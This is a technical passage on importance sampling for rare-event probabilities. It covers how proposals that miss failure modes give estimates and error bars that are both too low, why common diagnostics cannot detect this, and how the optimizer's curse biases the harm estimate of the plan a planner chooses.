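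In all of Glasserman and Wang's examples, the event can happen in more than one way. For each example, they give an efficient alternative that puts explicit weight on the less probable ways, which the recipe ignores. Chan and Lai (2007) extend this remedy in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, where they use mixtures of tilted proposals and prove them asymptotically optimal. Arief and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a normal mixture with one component at every locally most probable failure point is also efficient. All these remedies require the analyst to know where the modes are.

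### Why the estimate and the error bar are low together

The sample variance is itself an importance sampling estimate. Its main ingredient is the average of F(x)w(x)² over the draws, which has the expected value

Σ q(x)F(x)w(x)² = Σ π(x)F(x)w(x).

Each real failure contributes to the sum on the right in proportion to its weight, so the sum depends even more than p does on failures that the proposal rarely produces. In the two-sided example, the lower mode accounts for 88% of the failure probability and all but about one part in 10¹⁵ of this sum. A run that misses the lower mode therefore leaves out most of the failure probability and almost all of the variance.

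Estimating the variance accurately can take far more draws than estimating the probability itself. In the earlier lognormal example, where the logarithm of the weight has standard deviation σ = 4, the threshold for the probability estimate was e^(σ²/2), or about 3,000 draws. Applying the same divergence formula to the squared weights gives a threshold for the variance of e^(2σ²), the fourth power of the first, or about 8 × 10¹³ draws. Between these two thresholds, the probability estimate is roughly right but its error bar is still far too small.

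The sample relative error cannot exceed 100%, so the standard error is never larger than the estimate. If an estimate is a thousand times too low, its standard error is at most a thousandth of the true probability.

### A test that passes regardless of the problem

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a theorem about using the sample variance to decide when to stop. The test in question declares convergence when v, the square of the standard error, falls below a tolerance ε. The theorem covers the estimation of any average under the true distribution, provided the quantity averaged has a mean square of at most 1. For every such problem, there is a number of draws no greater than

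ε⁻² · 2^(1 + 1/ε³)

at which the test passes with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The exact number can vary from problem to problem, but the ceiling depends only on the tolerance. The number of draws that an accurate estimate really requires has no ceiling, so for a hard enough problem the test passes too early.

We can see why by sorting the possible weights into three groups at a given n. Weights much smaller than n add little to v, because each enters as (w/n)². Weights much larger than n almost never turn up, by Markov's inequality. So the test can fail only if weights comparable to n carry a substantial share of the true distribution. As n increases, different weights fall into this middle group, and their shares cannot add up to more than 1. At some n, the middle group must therefore carry very little of that distribution, and the test passes.

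For ε = 0.1 the ceiling is about 2 × 10³⁰³ draws, which is too large to be of practical use, and Chatterjee and Diaconis present the theorem as a conceptual proof that the test is flawed. They also give an example with realistic numbers. The true distribution is that of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the proposal uses a fair coin, and the quantity to estimate is the total probability, which is 1. As they raised the number of draws from one to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, and comparing it with the actual error showed that the test gave the wrong answer.

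Direct calculation explains the result. A draw with 50 heads has a weight of about 1/6,000. Outcomes with at least 70 heads make up 55% of the true distribution, but the fair coin produces them about once in 25,000 draws. The true standard deviation of the estimate is 53 at 1,000 draws and still 1.7 at a million draws.

The theorem concerns an absolute tolerance, which is unsuitable for a tiny probability because a run with no failures passes immediately. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that versions that divide by the estimate have similar problems, but they have no proof. The two-sided normal example shows that the sample relative error can also fail, though it fails in fewer cases. In a short run of the coin example, a few draws with many heads would dominate the total, so the sample relative error would be large, which would be a warning.

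### Stopping too early

Many analysts keep drawing until the sample relative error falls below a target. With a target of 10%, an analyst in the two-sided example would stop after about 450 draws. Taking more draws would only strengthen the analyst's false confidence, because the sample relative error would keep falling roughly as 1/√n.

In Choi and Glynn's explanation of early stopping, one kind of failure dominates the probability, and another may dominate the second moment. As before, failure depends on the average of k independent quantities, and the number of draws is e^(rk). If r is large enough for the draws to reach the first kind of failure but not the second, the sample relative error is temporarily small. Suppose the quantities are standard normal, failure means an average above a or below −b, and the proposal is centred at a. Choi and Glynn's formulas then imply that averages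 below −b dominate the second moment whenever b is less than 3a, the same limit of 3 that Arief and colleagues found.

The same formulas show when the sample relative error does give a warning. In a short run from an over-tilted proposal, the least extreme failures sampled dominate both the estimate and the second moment. Only a few draws land there, so the sample relative error stays near its ceiling. In the earlier over-tilted example with 1,000 draws, one draw usually supplies most of the estimate, and an analyst who looked at the weights would notice this. The two-sided case gives no such sign because a wide gap separates the modes, and no draws fall near the edge of the missing one.

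As an alternative to the variance, Choi and Glynn propose *logarithmic relative accuracy*, the limit of

−(1/k) · log |p̂/p − 1|

as k grows. If it equals δ, the error relative to the truth is roughly e^(−δk). For standard normal quantities and a proposal centred at θ, their theorem gives

accuracy(r) = min over failures x of [x²/2 + ½(r − (x − θ)²/2)⁺] − min over failures x of x²/2,

where⁺ replaces negative values with zero. The terms in x²/2 measure how small a share of the true probability the failures near x hold. The term with r measures how precisely the draws pin down that share, and it is zero if no draws get there. The minimum picks out the largest source of error.

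In their two-mode example, described earlier, the tilted proposal's accuracy rises as r/2 until r = 0.44 and then stays at 0.22 until the draws reach the lower mode. Plain simulation overtakes it at r = 0.94, because it reaches the lower mode sooner. With 20 quantities, r = 0.44 is roughly 7,000 draws and r = 0.94 is roughly 150 million. The better choice therefore depends on the budget, but ranking the proposals by variance gives the same order at every budget. Plain simulation can even have the smaller variance here, although the tilted proposal does better at any budget below r = 0.94. Choi and Glynn also prove that, in the limit, a mixture of proposals is as accurate at each budget as its best component.

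If the proposal had missed the more probable mode instead, the accuracy would be zero until the draws reached that mode. An analyst can learn this from the formula only by supplying the whole set of failures. Logarithmic relative accuracy therefore helps analysts compare proposals for a problem they already understand, but they can't get it from a run's draws alone.

### The share of the largest weight

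Chatterjee and Diaconis looked for a check that is not itself an importance sampling estimate. They propose dividing the largest weight in a run by the sum of all the weights, and averaging this share over repeated runs. If the average is below a limit such as 1%, they judge the number of draws sufficient. They argue that when a run is too short, its sum comes mostly from its few largest weights, so the share stays well away from zero. Conversely, they prove that an accurate estimate requires a small share, but their bound is too loose for practical use.

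The check worked in their coin example, where it was stable and showed that short runs had not converged. They also tried it on Donald Knuth's problem of estimating how many paths across a 10 × 10 grid never visit a point twice. The average share was above 20% at 1,000 draws, noticeably smaller around 10,000 and tiny at 100,000.

They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks one of N points with equal probability, while the true distribution puts slightly more than half its probability on the last point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Every point except the last has a weight of one half. If N is a million and each run has 1,000 draws, 99.9% of runs never hit the last point. In those runs, the estimate of the total probability is one half, the largest share of the total weight from any draw is 0.1%, and the sample variance is exactly zero. Averaging the largest share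 over 500 runs does not help much, since a single hit among them raises the average only to about 0.3%, still below the limit.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is meant to be the number of unweighted draws equivalent to n weighted ones. The usual formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It gives n if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if a single weight dominates.

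When an analyst applies the formula to the contributions F(x)w(x), it carries the same information as the sample relative error. Writing δ for the latter, computed with divisor n, and ESS for the effective sample size,

δ² = 1/ESS − 1/n.

The largest share, Q, is closely related to both, because 1/ESS always lies between Q² and Q. A run that passes one of these three checks by a wide margin therefore passes the others too, so their agreement is no additional evidence. In the two-sided example, the effective sample size is about 1,800 out of 10,000, but the same formula with the true moments gives about 10⁻¹⁰.

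### The shape of the tail

The *Pareto check*, from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), uses the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail is beyond them. It takes the largest weights (300 in a run of 10,000) and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails. The distribution's shape parameter, k̂ (unrelated to the k above), measures how slowly the tail declines. Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but in simulations by Vehtari and colleagues the estimates still improved at a useful speed after smoothing. They recommend that software warn the user when k̂ is above 0.7.

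Those simulations showed no jump at a shape of 0.5. With ordinary independent draws, the mean squared error falls like 1/n. In the simulations, it fell like n^(−0.87) at a shape of 0.5 and like n^(−0.6) at 0.7. At the latter rate, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of ten takes about 46 times as many draws instead of ten times. The effective sample size was also highly unreliable for plain importance sampling when k̂ was above 0.5.

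The check is good at detecting proposals that are too narrow. If the true distribution is standard normal and the proposal has the same centre but a smaller variance s², the tail shape is 1 − s². The proposal in the previous section's infinite-variance example has half the true variance, so the shape is exactly 0.5. A proposal with a fifth of the true variance has a shape of 0.8, which should trigger the warning in a long enough run.

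But k̂ describes only the weights seen so far. Vehtari and colleagues compared three pairs of true distribution and proposal whose tails differ. With 100 draws, the k̂ values were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64, too close to tell the pairs apart. With many more draws, they were 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28. The title of a later talk, *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* (Vehtari, 2022), calls the check "pre-asymptotic" because it concerns how an estimate behaves at the current number of draws. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), which presents an expanded version of the method, recommends k̂ as a measure of convergence speed for any Monte Carlo estimator. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) applies k̂ to variational inference, a fast way of approximating distributions in Bayesian statistics.

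The associated methods for stabilising an estimate do not correct underestimation. An older one caps every weight at √n times the average weight, which biases the estimate downwards. Pareto smoothing reduces this bias by replacing the largest weights with values expected from the fitted tail. It then caps them at the largest weight drawn, so it cannot correct for a missed mode whose weights are billions of times larger than any in the run.

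### The checks applied to three runs

The table compares three problems at 10,000 draws. The first has the same proposal as the two-sided example, but only X > 4 counts as failure, so the estimate is accurate. The second is the two-sided example. In the third, every draw is a failure and the weights are lognormal with σ = 4. The figures are typical values, exact or nearly exact for the first two problems and approximate for the third. All the checks use the contributions F(x)w(x).

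| | Failure above 4 only | Failure above 4 or below −3.5 | Lognormal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate as a share of the truth | about 100% | 12% | about half |
| Sample relative error | 2.1% | 2.1% | about 30% |
| Largest draw's share of the total | 0.1% | 0.1% | about a quarter |
| Effective sample size | 1,800 | 1,800 | about 10 |
| Pareto k̂ | well below 0 | well below 0 | above 1 |

All four checks flag the lognormal case. Its weights form a continuous range, so the largest weights in the run suggest that more sampling would produce larger ones. None of the checks distinguishes the first problem from the second.

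An analyst might instead apply the checks to the weights of all draws, including those that do not fail. In the two-sided example, this produces a warning. The logarithm of w(x) = e^(8 − 4x) has a standard deviation of 4 under the proposal, so the weights behave exactly as in the third problem. Their average should be 1 but is about half that in a typical run. However, the same warning appears when failure means only X > 4 and the estimate is accurate to 2%. The weights that cause it belong mostly to draws between 0 and 4, which are not failures and contribute nothing to the estimate of p.

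Such a warning is useful in the setting for which Vehtari and colleagues designed the check, because Bayesian statisticians often divide by the sum of the weights, so every weight affects the result. They also recommend checking the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest. If that quantity can be zero, as F can, they multiply by √(1 + F²) instead. For a failure indicator this factor is either 1 or √2, so this second check is nearly the same as a check on all the weights, and it gives a false alarm for many good rare-event proposals.

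### What no check on the draws can detect

The first two columns of the table agree because, when both problems are run with the same random numbers, they almost always produce the same data. The draws, the weights and the record of which draws failed differ only if a draw lands below −3.5, and the chance of that in 10,000 draws is 3 in 10 billion. Any check that uses only these data therefore gives the same result for both problems in almost every run, so if it accepts the accurate estimate, it also accepts the one that is eight times too low.

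The same argument holds for distributions other than the normal. If the proposal reaches a mode with probability ε per draw, the mode affects a run of n draws with probability at most nε, so no check on the draws can improve the chance of detecting it by more than that. This limit does not depend on the mode's true probability, so a mode could hold nearly all of p and every draw could still miss it.

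Detecting a missed mode takes information from outside the run, such as a proof about where failures can occur, a separate search for them, or draws from another distribution. In the two-sided example, plain simulation would probably reveal the lower mode, because 10,000 draws from the true distribution have about a 90% chance of including at least one failure below −3.5. The simulation's estimate would be much rougher, though, with a relative error of about 60%. For a mode with a true probability of one in a billion, plain simulation would need billions of draws.

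## Simulation studies in which the right answer is known

Missed modes also turn up in published experiments where the right answer could be computed separately. *Towards zero variance estimators for rare event probabilities* (Broniatowski and Caron, 2019) uses 100 independent normal quantities with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 1. Failure means that their average is above 0.28 or below −0.28, which has a probability of 0.01120. The usual proposal moves each quantity's mean to 0.28, the most probable failure point. A run of 1,000 draws, about half of them failures, gave an estimate of 0.01074, which is 4% too low, and no draw reached the lower mode.

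By direct calculation, the lower mode holds 4.3% of the failure probability. But a run of this size has a relative error of about 5% even for the upper mode alone, so one estimate that is 4% low is weak evidence. The lack of draws below −0.28 is stronger evidence, because this proposal produces such a draw only about once in 100 million. Broniatowski and Caron's method first picks a random target for the average beyond the limit, then draws the 100 quantities to match it. This removes the need to search for the most probable failure points, but it requires a formula for what counts as a failure.

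### Enclosing the failures with a classifier

For a system such as a driving algorithm, there is usually no such formula, and the analyst can only run the simulator and see whether the system fails. Arief and colleagues designed their method for this situation and compare it with two standard ones. The *cross-entropy method* builds a proposal in rounds, refitting it each time to the draws that came closest to failure. *Splitting*, which uses no weights, copies the draws nearest to failure, moves the copies at random, and repeats this at increasingly strict levels. Its estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each level. Either method can miss a mode if its early rounds move towards another one.

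Their own method aims for an upper bound on the failure probability:

1. Draw a first batch with any rare-event method, run the simulator on each draw, and label it as safe or a failure.
2. Assume that making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a safe outcome. Every point in the box between the origin and a safe draw must then be safe too. Anything outside these boxes might be a failure.
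3. Train a neural network to tell failures from safe draws, then adjust its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the boxes. The region it labels as failure now encloses every real failure.
4. Find the most probable point in the enclosing region, set aside everything on the far side of a plane through that point, and search what remains. Repeat until nothing is left. The points found are called *dominating points*.
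5. Draw from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred at each dominating point, and estimate the probability of the enclosing region by importance sampling.

The last step needs no further simulator runs, because the network classifies each draw as a failure or not. The network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so an integer-programming solver can do the searches in step 4. The boxes alone would also give an upper bound, but their jagged boundary has far more dominating points than the network's (64 versus 2 in a two-dimensional illustration).

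The assumption in step 2 is called *orthogonal monotonicity*. Arief and colleagues prove that, if it holds, the estimate is unlikely to fall below the true probability by more than a chosen fraction, and the number of draws needed grows only as a power of log(1/p). A badly trained network loosens the bound but does not make it wrong. Reversing the argument gives a lower bound, since every point more extreme than a known failure must also fail.

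The method guards against missed modes by counting unexplored regions as failures. The main version assumes that all failures lie in the quadrant where every input is positive. If we extended it to the earlier two-sided example by treating each side separately, draws centred at 4 would seldom include a safe one below zero. The method would then usually count every negative value as a failure and give a bound of at least one half, which is too high to be useful but would not be mistaken for evidence of safety.

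### Results on an artificial problem and a driving algorithm

In the artificial problem, two independent normal inputs have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the failure region has two dominating points. A parameter γ, which runs from 1 to 2, sets how rare failures are. At γ = 1.8, the failure probability is 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Arief and colleagues computed the trusted values from 50,000 draws of a mixture covering both points. They could build this mixture because they knew the failure region. They used 30,000 draws for the comparison.

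| Method | Result compared with the truth | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one normal distribution | about 50% too low | under 5% for γ below 2 |
| Cross-entropy, mixture of two | close | – |
| Splitting | 30–40% too low | – |
| Upper bound from the network | above the truth | about 40% at γ = 2 |
| Upper bound from the boxes alone | above the truth, up to 100 times looser than the network's | over 500% at γ = 2 |

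The single normal distribution covered only one of the two dominating points. Arief and colleagues define relative error as the variance divided by the squared mean, so a relative error of 5% for the whole estimate could mean a standard error as large as 22%. Even then, the true value would be more than four standard errors above the estimate.

Their own method took its first batch from this same faulty cross-entropy run, and the upper bound still held. They also tried a variant that uses the dominating points from step 4 but runs the real simulator in step 5. This variant has no guarantee, but its estimates were about as good as those of the two-part mixture, so the search had recovered the point that the first batch missed.

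In the driving problem, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The human driver's behaviour depends on 15 normally distributed random actions, one every four seconds, and a crash counts as failure. With 10,000 draws per method, plain simulation produced no crashes, so there was no trusted value to compare the other estimates with. The one-normal cross-entropy method and splitting both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from a 64-part mixture and from the variant without a guarantee, either of which could itself be too low. Arief and colleagues infer that the two stable estimates were too low, but the size of the error is unknown.

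The network's region had 42 dominating points at γ = 1, compared with 5,644 for the boxes, and its bounds were much tighter. But Arief and colleagues say only that this problem is close to monotone. Requiring monotonicity is a real restriction for a car, because harder braking by the driver in front may be more dangerous at one moment and harmless at another. Without exact monotonicity, a box around a safe draw can contain a crash, so the upper bound is no longer guaranteed.

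### The case for leaving out minor modes

Finding every dominating point can take a lot of computation. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that it is often unnecessary. They object to judging a proposal by its variance, because a minor mode can make the variance enormous even if a typical run never reaches that mode. All four also worked on the paper by Arief and colleagues.

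They therefore define efficiency by how close the estimate comes to the true probability p. For a small probability ε, let δ be the smallest number such that the estimate's relative error exceeds δ with probability at most ε. A method is *strongly probabilistically efficient* if, for every ε, δ shrinks to zero as failures become rarer, while the number of draws grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. It is *weakly* efficient if δ stays below some limit smaller than 1.

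The weak version is very permissive. An estimate that always settles at 1% of the truth has a δ of 0.99, so it qualifies.

Their main argument splits the failures into a part that the proposal covers well and an omitted part. Let p₂ be the true probability of the omitted part and q₂ the chance that a draw lands there. Let V be the variance of one draw's contribution from the covered part, divided by the square of that part's probability. Then

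δ ≤ √(V / (n(ε − nq₂))) + p₂/p.

The first term is ordinary sampling noise, and the second is the share of the probability that the run leaves out. The bound requires nq₂ to be well below ε, so a run almost certainly contains no draws from the omitted part. The number of draws therefore has to stay moderate.

From this they prove that, in the standard large deviations setting with finitely many dominating points, a proposal aimed only at the most probable one is strongly efficient. If several points tie for most probable, a mixture covering only those points is enough.

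The table gives three of their examples, each with 10,000 draws from a proposal aimed at one dominating point. The margins are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals.

| Failure event | Estimate | Trusted value | Share of p in the omitted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 30 random quantities too high or too low | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ ± 4% | 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002% |
| Ten-step random walk rises to a limit | 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ ± 6% | 9.51 × 10⁻⁸ | 15% |
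| The same walk rises or falls to a limit | 9.43 × 10⁻⁸ ± 7% | 1.90 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |

The sum is one of Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples. The variance of its one-point estimate grows without limit as the number of quantities increases, yet the estimate is accurate. None of ten million draws reached the low side, but that side holds almost none of the probability. Even with 10 quantities, it holds only 0.8%. This example fully supports Bai and colleagues.

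The one-sided walk supports them less than it seems to. Its most probable failures reach the limit at the tenth step, and the nine omitted points correspond to reaching it earlier. A walk aimed at the limit for step ten sometimes crosses it at step nine and drops back, so about 40 of every 10,000 draws landed in the omitted part anyway. The run therefore sampled failures around the nine points even though the proposal left those points out. Bai and colleagues noticed that this broke their condition on nq₂ and redrew the boundary of the omitted part to explain the good result.

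The results were similar in their test on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They added random noise to each of an image's 784 pixels and estimated the probability that the network would misread it. Ten billion plain draws gave trusted values from 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, depending on the noise level. Importance sampling with 100,000 draws gave nearly the same estimates whether the proposal used 1, 20 or 40 dominating points. A week of computing had found 100 such points, and there may be many more.

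Here the part beyond the first dominating point holds about 20% of the probability, and nearly 1% of draws from the one-point proposal land in it, so a run of 100,000 draws contains almost 900 that do. With only 100 draws per run, about 40% of runs would contain none, and their estimates would typically be about 20% too low.

At the highest noise level, a failure in that part has on average about 14 times the weight of a failure in the main part. A few heavily weighted draws make the confidence interval unreliable. With 10,000 draws, the 95% confidence intervals from one dominating point contained the trusted value only 88% of the time, compared with 95% for a mixture of 100 points.

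In the two-sided walk, the proposal misses one of two modes of equal size, so the estimate is half the true probability and about 30 standard errors below it. Bai and colleagues count this as weakly efficient because the order of magnitude is right. That may be enough for an engineer who needs only that, but someone checking whether the probability is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ would wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that it is.

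### Whether the omitted mode matters

The two papers are mathematically consistent. As the two-sided normal problem showed, missing a mode matters little for very rare failures if that mode is the less probable one. Bai and colleagues limit themselves to this harmless case by assuming that the analyst has found the most probable failure point. Arief and colleagues consider automatic searches that may have stopped at a less probable one.

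So it matters how much of the failure probability the omitted modes hold, and the analyst usually does not know this. Comparing the modes' most probable points is not always enough, because minor modes can add up. If a thousand minor modes each hold 1% as much probability as the main mode, together they hold ten times as much as the main mode.

Bai and colleagues give their own warning example in their closing section. Failures lie above 4 or below −4.04 in standard units, and the proposal is centred at 4. Because 4 is the most probable failure point, the method is strongly efficient. But a failure below −4.04 is 84% as probable as one above 4, and a draw from the proposal lands there with a probability of only 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low.

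By the theorem, this gap closes as failures become rarer, but here it closes very slowly. If we move both limits outwards while keeping their ratio fixed, the shortfall drops below 10% only when the failure probability is around 10⁻⁴⁹. Taking more draws is not a practical fix, since the theory requires a moderate number. Bai and colleagues call for new diagnostics and advise using the established variance criteria wherever it is feasible to find all the dominating points.

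### Reliability models and error bars that shrink

The error bar can mislead in another way when engineers model highly reliable systems, such as fault-tolerant computers. In these models, components fail rarely and are repaired quickly, and the whole system goes down only if several fail before a repair. In *On numerical problems in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*, Tuffin (2004) points out that researchers had concentrated on reducing the variance and had neglected how well a run estimates that variance.

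A small hypothetical system shows how this can go wrong. Its common components fail at a total rate of ε and its rarely failing ones at a total rate of ε². Repairs occur at rate 1, and each one restores every component. The system goes down if a rarely failing component and any other component are down together, or if four common components are down together. The first kind of failure has a probability of about 2ε² per cycle, and the second about ε³.

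A simple form of *failure biasing*, a standard proposal for such systems, makes the next failure as likely as a repair but leaves the mix of failing components unchanged. One draw in eight then takes the four-component route. The other route still needs a rarely failing component, so a draw takes it with a probability of only about ε. Direct calculation for runs of 10,000 draws gives these typical results:

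| ε | True probability | Typical estimate | Typical sample relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about right | 10% |
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about right | 30% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about right | 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.6% |

At first the sample relative error correctly rises as failures become rarer. Once ε falls to 10⁻⁵, about 88% of runs contain no failure from the main route. In those runs, every failure has the same weight, the sample relative error drops to 2.6%, and the estimate is 200,000 times too low. The true relative error at this ε is about 300%. An analyst who saw only the last two rows might conclude that the method works well for very rare failures.

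Tuffin's remedy is a condition called being *well estimated*. As Bai and colleagues describe it, the paths that contribute most to the probability must all stay common under the proposal, however small ε becomes. The main route in this example breaks the condition because its share of the draws shrinks as ε does. Checking the condition requires knowing which paths contribute most.

A proposal whose relative error stays bounded as failures become rarer avoids this collapse of the estimate, but its error bar can still be wrong. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues note in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that bounded relative error does not control the variance of the sample variance. Suppose a path holds a share ε of the failure probability and the proposal samples it with probability ε². Missing the path hardly changes the estimate, but the path adds 1 to the squared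 relative error of a single draw, however small ε is. When ε is tiny, a typical run never samples the path, so its error bar omits this contribution.

### Systems whose failure modes are unknown

A study can compare an estimate with the truth only if the truth can be found some other way. In the examples above, the researchers either understood the failure region well enough to cover all of it or could run enough plain draws. The digit classifier is the most informative case for learned systems, because plain simulation does not depend on anyone knowing the failure modes. But ten billion draws were feasible only because each was a single pass through a small network. For a crash probability near 10⁻⁸ in the car-following problem, Arief and colleagues put the time needed for plain simulation at 3.7 months.

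The size of the errors in these studies also depends on how the researchers divided the probability among the modes. We therefore can't use the studies to predict how large an error to expect in a new system, or how often a search will overlook a major mode. Estimating either would require testing searches on a varied set of realistic systems with known failure probabilities, while hiding the failure modes from the people running the searches.

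When the truth is unknown, researchers can compare methods, as Arief and colleagues did for the driving algorithm. If one estimate is well below another and neither is just noise, the lower one is probably missing something. Even if all the methods agree, they may have missed the same mode, particularly if they started from the same batch of draws.

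## Calculations of what happens when the plan with the lowest estimate is chosen

A planner that screens AI plans estimates the harm of many candidates and acts on the one with the lowest estimate. This selection makes the chosen plan's estimate too low on average, even if each plan's estimate is unbiased.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper of that title. Someone who always takes the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this in a few lines for choosing the option with the highest estimated value. Adapted to choosing the plan with the lowest estimated harm, the proof goes as follows.

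Let plan j have true harm probability pⱼ and an unbiased estimate p̂ⱼ. Call the plan with the lowest estimate c, for chosen, and the plan with the lowest true harm b, for best. Then

p̂_c − p_c ≤ p̂_b − p_c ≤ p̂_b − p_b.

The first step holds because c has the lowest estimate, and the second because b has the lowest true harm. The best plan does not depend on the draws, so the right-hand side is the error of an unbiased estimate for a fixed plan and averages zero. The left-hand side, the error for the chosen plan, therefore averages zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if the best plan has the lowest estimate in practically every run.

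The proof doesn't require the estimates to be independent, equally accurate or normally distributed, so it applies to importance sampling without changes. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives the same optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality for decisions that vary continuously, such as the weights in an investment portfolio.

### The size of the bias when errors follow a bell curve

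Suppose all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. In Smith and Winkler's table, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the average error of the option with the best estimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The error then grows slowly, to about 2.5 standard deviations with a hundred options and 4.9 with a million. If the standard deviation is 10% of the true value, the lowest of ten estimates is about 15% too low on average, and the lowest of a million is about 49% too low. A safety margin of a factor of ten would easily cover either error.

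The bias shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler also took three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the estimates. The figures they first printed for this case were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces them:

| Distance Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Average error as first printed | Corrected average error |
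|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

They attributed the mistake to their simulation model. Direct calculation shows that the original figures match the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the *best* option. The corrected figures use the true value of the option actually chosen instead.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two by an identity. Written for harm, it is

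(p_c − p̂_c) = (p_b − p̂_c) + (p_c − p_b).

The last term is the *regret*, the extra harm from picking the wrong plan. At Δ = 1 the regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32 standard deviations.

A formula covers options whose true values are themselves scattered. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. If true values vary with standard deviation s and the independent errors have standard deviation e, the best-looking of K candidates is overstated on average by

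κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ_K is the bell-curve figure above, 1.54 for ten. With s equal to e, the bias for ten candidates is 1.09e. With s three times e, it is 0.49e.

### Ten plans with a mode that runs often miss

When importance sampling rarely samples one mode, its estimates don't follow a bell curve. For example, a plan might have a harm probability of 10⁻⁵, with 10⁻⁶ in a mode that every run measures correctly and 9 × 10⁻⁶ in a second mode that the proposal reaches once in 10,000 draws. Each draw from the second mode has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.09, so in a run of 12,000 draws it adds 0.09/12,000 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimate.

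| Hits on the second mode | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰ = 30.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 36.1% | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 21.7% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 or more | 12.0% | 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ or more |

The average number of hits is 1.2, so the average estimate is 10⁻⁶ + 1.2 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵, which is the true probability. But three runs in ten get no hits and give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low.

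If ten such plans each get their own 12,000 draws, the chance that all ten runs hit the second mode is 0.699¹⁰, or 2.8%. So there is a 97% chance that at least one run misses it and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about an eighth of the true harm.

The bell-curve benchmark is a poor guide here. The true standard deviation of one estimate is 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, and subtracting 1.54 standard deviations from the true probability gives a negative number. An analyst would not know the true standard deviation and would use the run's standard error instead. If that is 2% of the estimate, as in the earlier two-sided example, the correction for picking the lowest of ten estimates is 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the actual error is 9 × 10⁻⁶.

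All ten plans are equally harmful, so it makes no difference which one the planner picks. The damage comes from believing the estimate, for instance if the planner accepts a plan because its estimate is low but would have rejected all ten based on their true level of harm.

### Unsafe plans among safe ones

Picking the wrong plan becomes costly once some of the candidates are safer. Let five plans be unsafe, as above, and let the other five have a harm of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which every run measures correctly. An unsafe plan beats the safe ones only if its run misses the second mode, because a single hit already lifts its estimate to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that all five unsafe plans register a hit is

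0.699⁵ = 16.7%,

and only then does the lowest estimate belong to a safe plan. In the other 83% of cases the planner picks an unsafe one. Picking at random, with no estimates at all, would do so 50% of the time.

The average true harm of the chosen plan is 0.833 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.167 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a random pick and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a safe plan. Its average estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ too low. The identity above splits this gap into two parts. The estimate is 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ below a safe plan's true harm, and the other 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ is regret, so nearly all of the error in this example is real additional harm.

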